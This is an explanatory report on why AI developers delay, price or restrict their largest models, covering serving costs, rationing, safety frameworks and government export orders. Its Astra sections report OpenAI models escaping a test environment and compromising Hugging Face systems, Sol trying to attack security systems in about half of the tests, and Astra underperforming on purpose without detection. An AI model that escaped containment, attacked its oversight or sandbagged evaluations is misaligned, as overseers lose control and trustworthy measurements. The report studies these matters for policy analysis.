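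Behemoth could score well on benchmarks and still disappoint Meta's staff, because it uses 17 times as many parameters per token as Maverick and would have to be much better to be worth the extra cost. Distillation makes that harder, because a student model that learns well reduces the teacher's advantage. SemiAnalysis went further in mid-2025 and called Behemoth an "epic fail", but that was an outside judgement. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a survey of the family, describes Scout and Maverick as released and Behemoth only as a previewed teacher.

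### Claude 3.5 Opus

Much less is known about Claude 3.5 Opus. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it promised to release Haiku and Opus versions later that year. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted that promise at the time, and in *Wayback Machine* (2024) he compared archived copies of Anthropic's list of models. On 8 October, the list still gave "Later this year" for both. By 22 October, Opus had been removed but Haiku was still listed.

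Willison inferred that Anthropic had cancelled Opus or delayed it indefinitely, and expected the new version of Sonnet to remain the company's best model for some time. The change to the list is good evidence that Anthropic's plans had changed, but it does not explain why. Anthropic might have found Opus too weak or too expensive to offer, or might never have finished training it. Amodei's denial does not settle this, because it was about how Anthropic had trained Sonnet. Willison quoted the denial in January 2025 and also noted Amodei's statement that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. There is no comparable figure for Opus.

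Behemoth is a stronger example than Claude 3.5 Opus of a large model that disappointed its developer, because two newspapers reported that it performed poorly and Meta had confirmed that it existed and was in training. For Claude 3.5 Opus, the public record shows only that Anthropic promised the model and later removed the promise.

### Releasing early or waiting for the family

A developer that finishes a small model early can release it at once or hold it until the largest is ready. Meta combined these approaches with Llama 3, releasing the 8B and 70B in April 2024 and replacing both in July when the 405B was ready. Willison wrote in *Introducing Llama 3.1* that users had waited months for the largest Llama 3 and received a whole new family instead.

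The July versions supported more languages and much longer documents than the April models, which Meta had intended for use in English, and the versions trained to follow instructions could also use tools. The finished 405B may have contributed to the improvement, because Meta used it in post-training the smaller models. The instruction-following 8B's score rose from 29.1 to 51.9 on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and from 60.4 to 72.6 on the programming test HumanEval, but fell from 34.6 to 30.4 on GPQA, a difficult science test. Before post-training, the 8B scored 66.7 on the general-knowledge test MMLU in both versions. That suggests most of the gain came from post-training, but Meta made other changes to that stage too.

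Releasing early gave users a working model three months sooner, but anyone who built a product on the April versions then had to decide whether to test and adopt the new ones. Meta made a similar choice with Muse. According to the news aggregator AiSeek (2026), it released Muse Wonder about six months after the first Muse Spark and describes it as more capable than Muse Spark Open.

Holding back the smaller models makes sense when the largest is nearly ready and can still improve them. It is riskier when nobody knows whether the largest will be good enough to release. If Meta had held back Scout and Maverick until Behemoth was ready, both would still have been unreleased in August 2025, when the New York Times reported that Meta had given up on Behemoth.

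## Deciding whether and at what price to serve the largest model

A developer that has finished its largest model has to decide whether it has enough chips to run the model for customers, and what to charge. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 despite chip shortages, and both companies limited how much customers could use them. Companies may also hold a model back for commercial reasons, such as keeping it away from rivals, but there is less evidence for this.

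### Computation, memory and speed

Answering a request takes only two of the training rule's six operations per parameter:

computation per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, so each token takes about 810 billion operations. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is four times as large but uses only 49 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about 98 billion operations per token.

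The chips also have to hold the whole model in memory. At two bytes per parameter, 405 billion parameters need 810 GB. A server with eight 80 GB chips has only 640 GB, so the model needs a second server. Storing each parameter in one byte reduces the model to 405 GB, so it fits on one server, but this can make its answers slightly worse.

Each conversation also takes up memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it reads or writes. For Llama 3.1 405B, these come to about half a megabyte per token, or 66 GB for a conversation of 128,000 tokens, the longest it supports. A server holding the one-byte version has 235 GB left over, enough for three such conversations. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate, based partly on memory supply, that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions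 on efficient open models.

Speed depends largely on how fast the chips can read the parameters from memory, which they must do for each new token. Eight NVIDIA H100 chips can together read about 27,000 GB per second. They take about 15 milliseconds to read 405 GB of parameters, so one user can receive at most about 66 tokens per second.

The server can use the same pass through the parameters to write a token for each of many users, which is called batching. Suppose the server costs $20 an hour. With one user at a time, a million output tokens would cost about $84. With 32 short conversations at once, the same number of tokens would cost about $2.60, and each user would notice little difference in speed. Much larger batches slow everyone down. The developer pays for the same chips whether or not the batches are full, so a large model with few users can be very expensive per answer.

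Output tokens cost more to produce than input tokens because a model can process many input tokens at once but must generate output one token at a time. A 405-billion-parameter model on eight chips would take roughly 50 seconds to process 200,000 input tokens at the speed per chip that Meta reached in training. Generating 20,000 output tokens on the same chips would take at least five minutes. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists output tokens at five times the price of input tokens for every model.

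Customers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, and OpenAI charges double for up to twice the speed on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic halves its prices for batch processing, in which customers submit many requests together and wait for the results.

### The price of one job

Suppose a customer asks a model to read 200,000 tokens of documents and write 20,000 tokens in reply. On Fable 5, the input costs $2 at $10 per million tokens and the output costs $1 at $50 per million, for a total of $3. The table gives the price of the same job on other models at standard list prices.

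| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Price of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 | $0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $1.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $2.40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $3.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $3.00 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 | $7.50 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | $75 | $150 | $18.00 |

GPT-4.5 could not read 200,000 tokens in one request, so a customer would have had to split the job.

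These prices don't necessarily reflect what the models cost to run, because a developer can sell a model at a loss to win customers or charge far more than its running cost. Anthropic cut the price of its most capable restricted model by 60% between April and June 2026, when it replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, which it described as comparable or somewhat stronger. As with Opus 4.5, the price cut alone does not show whether the model became smaller or cheaper to run.

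Some evidence suggests that running costs mattered. WaveSpeedAI (2026), a company blog, quotes a leaked Anthropic draft that describes the new tier of model as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models". According to the blog, the model was very expensive to run, and Anthropic was working to make it much more efficient before a general release. But this is a second-hand account of a draft, and it does not show how much of the later price cut came from the efficiency work.

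The price per token can also be a poor guide to a customer's bill. When Fable 5 launched, The Decoder pointed out that the model's real cost would depend on how many tokens it used per task. Agents also often send the same material to the model at every step, and developers charge less for input the model has already processed. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it kept the base price at $10 and $50 but cut the price of this repeated input by 75%, Axios reported. For an agent that rereads 200,000 tokens 50 times, that part of the bill would fall from $10 to $2.50.

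### Rationing GPT-4.5 and Claude Fable 5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a research preview. At first, ChatGPT subscribers could use it only on the $200-a-month Pro plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a giant, expensive model and wrote that the company had run out of GPUs. He said OpenAI would add tens of thousands more the following week and then open the model to the cheaper Plus plan, which it did.

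OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 through the API from the first day but warned that it might not keep it there. On 14 April, it announced that it would remove the model in July, saying that its new GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many important tasks at a much lower cost. At GPT-4.1's launch prices of $2 and $8, the job in the table would have cost $0.56, about a thirtieth of its price on GPT-4.5.

Anthropic also put the tightest limits on subscribers when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, expecting demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day, while subscribers were due to lose the model after two weeks unless they paid extra. Paying by the token gives customers a reason to use less of an expensive model, but subscribers pay a fixed fee, so Anthropic had to limit their use some other way.

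The plan changed several times, partly because a US government order led Anthropic to suspend the model three days after launch.

| Date in 2026 | Terms for subscribers |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Included in paid plans until 22 June |
| 12 June | Suspended for everyone |
| 1 July | Included again until 7 July, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit |
| 8 July | Extended to 12 July |
| 12 July | Extended to 19 July |
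| 20 July | Included in Max and Team Premium plans, for up to half of the weekly limit; Pro and Team Standard subscribers pay by use |

The terms for early July come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Android Authority (2026) reported that Anthropic made the first extension after an online backlash. With the extensions, Pro subscribers had the model in their plans for about 22 days instead of the 14 Anthropic first promised.

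From 20 July, Pro and Team Standard subscribers received a one-time credit of $100, enough for 33 jobs like the one in the table. Max subscribers kept the model but could use it less. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that a temporary increase in everyone's limits ended the same day, which cut regular limits by a third. Fable 5's allowance was half of the regular limit, so it also fell by a third.

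Anthropic cited a lack of capacity. It told customers that demand had been higher than expected and that it had widened access as more computing power became available, according to Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026). The Decoder thought Anthropic had kept the model in some plans because of competition, since OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well at a third of the cost. Sol's list price for output was $30 per million tokens, 60% of Fable 5's, so the one-third cost probably also reflects Sol using fewer tokens per task.

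Willison (2026) made the same argument on 12 July, writing that OpenAI was gaining users because of the uncertainty about Fable 5. He noted that OpenAI had temporarily removed its five-hour usage limit just as Anthropic was extending its deadline again. Six days later, in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), he asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. The timing fits this explanation, but Anthropic did not give competition as a reason.

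Willison also wondered whether Anthropic would have to train less to serve Fable 5, since training and serving use the same chips. Anthropic was adding chips quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. But demand for chips still exceeded supply.

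Anthropic kept limits on subscribers' access after the launch. Its help page *Claude Fable models on your plan*, which also covers the later Fable 5.2, lists the models as included only in the more expensive plans, for up to half of the weekly limit. Pro subscribers pay by use, so Anthropic has only partly carried out its launch-day plan to return the model to subscriptions. By contrast, OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra, which has the same list price as Fable 5, to selected organisations, but said that within days it would include the model in the existing allowances on all paid plans from Plus upwards.

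Neither GPT-4.5 nor Fable 5 is an example of a chip shortage delaying a model's first release. In both cases, the developer limited use after the launch, and customers willing to pay by the token could use the model from the first day.

### What a developer saves by waiting

A developer can also wait for a model of the same ability to become cheaper to run. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of five benchmarks for Epoch AI. They found that the price fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 line of models could reach 75% on a difficult science test for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents per question.

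Prices fell fastest at the beginning, by 66% in a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. At the average rate, work that costs $3.00 at launch would cost $1.59 after three months and about $0.24 after a year. At the early rate, it would cost $1.02 after three months. Even at that rate, waiting 13 days, the length of the GPT-5.6 preview, would save only about 14%. Falling prices could be a reason to hold a model for several months, but they are a weak reason for a two-week preview.

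Estimates of the trend vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier studies that found yearly price falls ranging from about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Benchmarks are also an imperfect measure of paid work, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge. They suggest that companies may briefly charge extra when they are first to reach a new level, in which case part of the early fall reflects lower profit rather than lower cost. Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, raised the opposite problem, that unprofitable AI companies may be selling below cost.

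The figures also compare different models. Luna made o3's level of performance cheap, but o3 itself did not become 725 times cheaper to run. If a developer held back its largest model for a year, a rival's small model might by then do the same work for much less. Anthropic's prices for its largest models fell more slowly after June. Fable 5.2, released in November, cost 20% less than Fable 5 and was more capable.

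### Commercial reasons for holding a model back

A developer may worry that rivals will copy a model by training their own on its answers, and Anthropic has publicly expressed this worry. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it had previously found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities for "competing models in authoritarian countries". Fable 5's filters also redirect such attempts to Opus 4.8. Anthropic presented the redirection as a safety measure, because a copied model could be released without proper safeguards, but it also protects Anthropic's business.

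Price alone does little to prevent copying. At Fable 5's list price, a billion output tokens cost $50,000, which is very little for a company that trains large models. Limiting access to known customers would make copying easier to detect, and delaying the release would make rivals start later. But Anthropic gave copying as a reason to filter requests, not as a reason for the release date, so the idea that developers delay their largest models to prevent copying is an inference.

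The first customers could value exclusive access because it lets them use a model before their competitors. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, Apple was among the companies with access to Mythos Preview and could then use Mythos 5. But Anthropic does not seem to have charged extra for exclusivity after the first preview. Mythos 5 cost the same as the public Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same starting price as Fable 5.2. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much, which could reflect exclusivity, higher running costs or both. Exclusivity could also help Anthropic win large customers even if it doesn't charge extra for it, though there is no direct evidence that this was a motive.

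Since 2019, people have suspected that companies hold back models for publicity. That year, OpenAI described the largest GPT-2 as too risky to release at once, and some researchers accused it of seeking attention. OpenAI said it was concerned about malicious uses, such as fake news and spam. Anthropic also had a reason to seek publicity in 2026. Verdict reported in June that the company had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible stock market listing. A model described as too powerful for the public could impress investors, but so could one that customers were already paying for. Releasing a model early also brought Anthropic attention. When the company released Fable 5.1 in September, before OpenAI had released Astra, the investor Gavin Baker called it "quite a flex", according to Axios.

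Anthropic attributed the timing of Fable 5's release to its safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Fortune (2026) that it was releasing the model because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". The company wrote in its launch announcement that it had wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as possible, even if that meant blocking too many harmless requests. These statements do not rule out other motives, but accepting broader blocks to launch sooner is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep the model scarce.

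The cost of waiting depends on what else the developer could do with its chips. If some are idle, it loses whatever profit it could have made on the model. If all are busy, serving the largest model means doing less of something else. The job in the table earns Anthropic twice as much on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 needs three times as much chip time, each hour of chip time earns a third less than on Opus 4.8, and if it needs one and a half times as much, each hour earns a third more. Anthropic does not publish how much chip time each model needs, so outsiders cannot tell whether limiting Fable 5 cost or saved it money.

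A developer that withholds or heavily restricts a model can also lose customers who would have paid for its other models, and it may not get them back when it lifts the limits. Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted their work. Fable 5.1 reduced those interruptions by 85% for medical and biology questions.

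## Testing for dangerous capabilities before setting a release date

A developer with enough chips to serve its most capable model may still have to finish safety tests before it can set a release date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published policies that call for stronger protections when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, added safeguards and began releasing the model on 3 September.

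### From testing to a release decision

The companies' rules differ in detail but describe roughly the same procedure:

1. The developer tests the model with its safeguards removed.
2. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.
3. If so, it builds protections against the harm that the threshold describes.
4. It tests how well those protections work.
5. It decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for a release, and on what terms.

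Developers remove a model's safeguards before testing it because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers may also train the model further, as an attacker could. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's capabilities, because people may find better ways to use the model after its release.

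OpenAI starts with automated tests. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower work, such as expert trials. A second report covers the planned safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or different terms of release. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can reject the group's advice.

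Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats the scale of a release as part of its risk, so protections that are too weak for general availability may be good enough for a small preview. This can lead to a staged release. Google DeepMind may also skip the full assessment when it gives a model to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the risk.

### The rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

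OpenAI and Google DeepMind make release depend on a judgement that the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead calls for weighing a model's risks against its benefits.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the rules | April 2025 | July 2026 | April 2026 |
| Areas with thresholds | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
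| Condition for release | Models need "safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm before they are deployed" | A report explains whether "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits" | Release happens "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable" |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |

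OpenAI has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal.

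Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold is less specific. A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Before releasing such a model, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither company gives a number for how low the risk must be.

Anthropic's rules connect thresholds to release dates more loosely. None of its four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so the cybersecurity limits on Mythos Preview and Fable 5 seem to have a different basis. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months instead of with each model, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

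Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were stricter. In the 2025 version, the company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The first version also committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

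Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

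### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised parts of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Astra was not involved. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it made its research systems more secure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause and the security measures.

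Astra's own test results led to further restrictions. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, whereas it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cybersecurity.

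Many training and testing jobs for Astra were still on hold on 18 August, along with OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitored. On 28 August, the company restarted a large training run, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The release began two days later. The restarted run appears to have been for future versions of Astra, so it probably did not delay this release.

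OpenAI tested Astra and Sol without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave these results:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known software flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit recently disclosed flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known software flaws | 42.4% | 30.3% |
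| SRE-Bench | Work out how software functions without its source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench could overstate Astra's ability, because its training data may have included information about some of the flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded about seven times as often as Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws, which OpenAI said it was disclosing to the software's maintainers. Sol's much lower score on the new test could mean that it had learned about the older flaws in training, or that the recent ones were harder to exploit.

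Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits. This matches much of the first definition of Critical, but the definition requires success on "many" systems, and OpenAI did not publish how many it had tested. The rating was a judgement based on all the evidence rather than a single score, which OpenAI's rules allow.

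### Astra's safeguards and the decision to release it

OpenAI had to protect against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had requested. To test for misuse, it tried to get disallowed help with cyberattacks using jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because the test used jailbreaks, its results do not show how often ordinary requests would get through. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring to catch requests that the model does not refuse.

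To test whether the models would take actions nobody had requested, OpenAI gave them very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. It ran these tests without the safeguards that would normally block such attempts. Astra never tried to attack, while Sol tried in 56% of tests according to OpenAI's post of 1 September, but in 48.2% according to its launch page two days later. OpenAI does not explain the difference on either page.

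OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of Sol, the earlier model. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without being caught. Capability tests can therefore miss a dangerous ability if a model deliberately performs badly. This matters less for Astra's cybersecurity rating, which was already the highest possible, than for its ratings in other areas or for later models. OpenAI found the weakness by instructing Astra to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

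OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the standard in its own rules. It released the model to selected organisations first and limited what it would do for most users. At launch, Astra could review code for security problems and help fix them, but it refused more advanced work such as building an exploit to prove a flaw was real. OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

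The steps overlapped in practice. OpenAI confirmed the rating only two days before the release, so it must have built most of the protections while it was still unsure whether Astra was Critical. Its rules encourage this, since staff are supposed to start on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. The release came 27 days after the first announcement, but the length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had not given an earlier release date.

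It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its rules for Critical models. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote there that it expected to update the rules before any model reached that level. On 18 August, it was still promising an update, and Astra work that met the new security requirements was continuing. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the rating, or that its new requirements were the missing standard. On a stricter reading, it should have stopped all development until it had written the standard down.

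Anthropic disagreed that its own models needed such a pause, telling Axios that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one.

### Capability and size

The most capable model in a family is usually the first to cross a threshold, because thresholds are defined by what a model can do. That model is often the largest, since more parameters and training compute tend to make a model more capable. If the smaller models stay below the threshold, the developer can release them with its existing protections while it prepares new ones for the largest. Safety testing could therefore be one reason the largest model arrives last.

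A model's size does not directly delay its release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules set no threshold by parameter count, and Google DeepMind uses size only as one of several clues to whether an updated model needs a full new assessment. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 rules that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. By then, GPT-4.5, which Sam Altman called giant, had been available for almost seven weeks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, yet Anthropic gave them different limits on use. OpenAI has not said how large Astra is, so its delay is evidence only about capability.

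A smaller model can also reach a threshold later, as training methods improve. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, matched the earlier o3 line on a difficult science test. If small models make similar progress in cybersecurity, a future one could cross a threshold that only the largest model crosses today.

OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards and so to need few new ones for most releases. The first model to cross a capability threshold is therefore likely to face the longest delay, whatever its size, and later models may not need to be held back for long.

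The rules also make it easier to release some smaller models. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from one below the High threshold normally needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think it has become much more capable. This exemption does not cover a small model trained from one that has already crossed the threshold. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, Fortune reported.

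### Developers that grade themselves

All three companies write their own rules, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the latest version of that framework an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 rules, says they do not make clear how much assurance the company needs that its safeguards against misuse will work.

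The release of Astra illustrates the second problem. OpenAI published a refusal rate of 91.5% but not the rate below which it would have postponed the launch. Outsiders can see that Astra's safeguards performed better than Sol's, but this doesn't show that they were good enough, because a more dangerous model may need better safeguards.

The companies allow some outside checks. OpenAI plans to use outside testers when it considers deeper tests necessary and testers are available. Anthropic requires an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report's public version omits significant information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, can request a review in other cases. Anthropic also shares the complete report with at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns anonymously. These checks make it harder to hide a bad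 result, but the companies still make the final decision.

OpenAI gave Astra the highest danger rating, paused work and accepted higher monitoring costs, which is some evidence that developers do not always grade their own models leniently. However, the rating also signaled to customers that Astra was unusually capable. The decision that the safeguards were sufficient tested OpenAI's independence more directly, because it allowed the company to start selling the model.

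### When a rival releases a risky model

OpenAI's 2025 rules allow it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. In April 2025, Fortune quoted several critics of this rule. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were fixed.

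OpenAI says its own restrictions can do less to reduce the total risk once a rival's dangerous model is widely available. Under its rules, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model before lowering its own safeguards. It can then lower them only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its protections remain stronger than the rival's.

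Requiring OpenAI's safeguards to be stronger than a rival's is a weak condition by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests and the rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could reduce its figure to 45% and still meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent such a reduction, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the risk had increased. If several developers followed the same rule, each could lower its safeguards in response to the weakest competitor.

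The other two companies also take competitors into account. Under Google DeepMind's rules, a release may add little risk if similarly capable models with weak protections are already public. The rules do not require the company to announce that it relied on this argument, so on paper they are less restrictive than OpenAI's rule, which attracted the criticism. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report when a comparison with other developers' models plays a major role in the decision. The report must describe the competition and explain how it affected the assessment.

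There is no sign that OpenAI used the rule for Astra. OpenAI would have had to acknowledge publicly that it was using the rule, and it instead justified the release by arguing that Astra's own safeguards were sufficient.

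## Government review, export orders and regional delays

Governments can also affect when a model comes out and who can use it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone three days after launching it. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about twenty customers at the White House's request. In Europe, data protection law has been the most common reason for late releases.

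These cases differ in how much choice the developer has.

| Type of action | What the government does | Can the developer refuse? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks a company to change one release | Legally, yes | GPT-5.6 |
| Voluntary review | Tests models that companies choose to submit | Yes | The review process in the June 2026 executive order |
| Binding order | Forbids a company from supplying a model to certain people | No, unless a court overturns the order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
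| Ordinary regulation | Sets rules in advance for every company | No | European data protection law |

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump began his second term by cancelling a rule that required AI companies to submit safety tests to the government. His administration became more cautious after Anthropic and OpenAI developed models with advanced hacking abilities. According to the accounting firm EY, the administration announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers had agreed to give early access to their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department.

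An executive order on the subject was nearly ready later that month, but the White House abruptly postponed it after inviting AI executives to the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed version allows up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

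The order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with four parts:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. The decision depends on classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
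3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe this period as coming before public release. The order sets no length for the period when only those partners have the model. If the government received a model on 1 March and used all its time, the partners could start on 31 March, and everyone else would wait longer. But a review does not have to delay a release, because the government can finish early and can run its tests while the developer runs its own.

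The process covers only cybersecurity, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good enough at hacking. A model's size does not affect whether it is covered.

The order also rules out using its review provisions to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The government keeps its powers under other laws, such as export controls. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications", citing its classified benchmarks and government-run review period.

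### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. The government then learned of a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, citing national security.

The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. US export law generally treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, wherever that person is. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American users, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic's older models, such as Opus 4.8, were not affected.

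On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic restored the model on its own services first and said Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services would follow as soon as possible.

The first approval was therefore for the version with fewer safeguards. One likely reason is that Anthropic could identify which of its Mythos 5 partners were American, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public.

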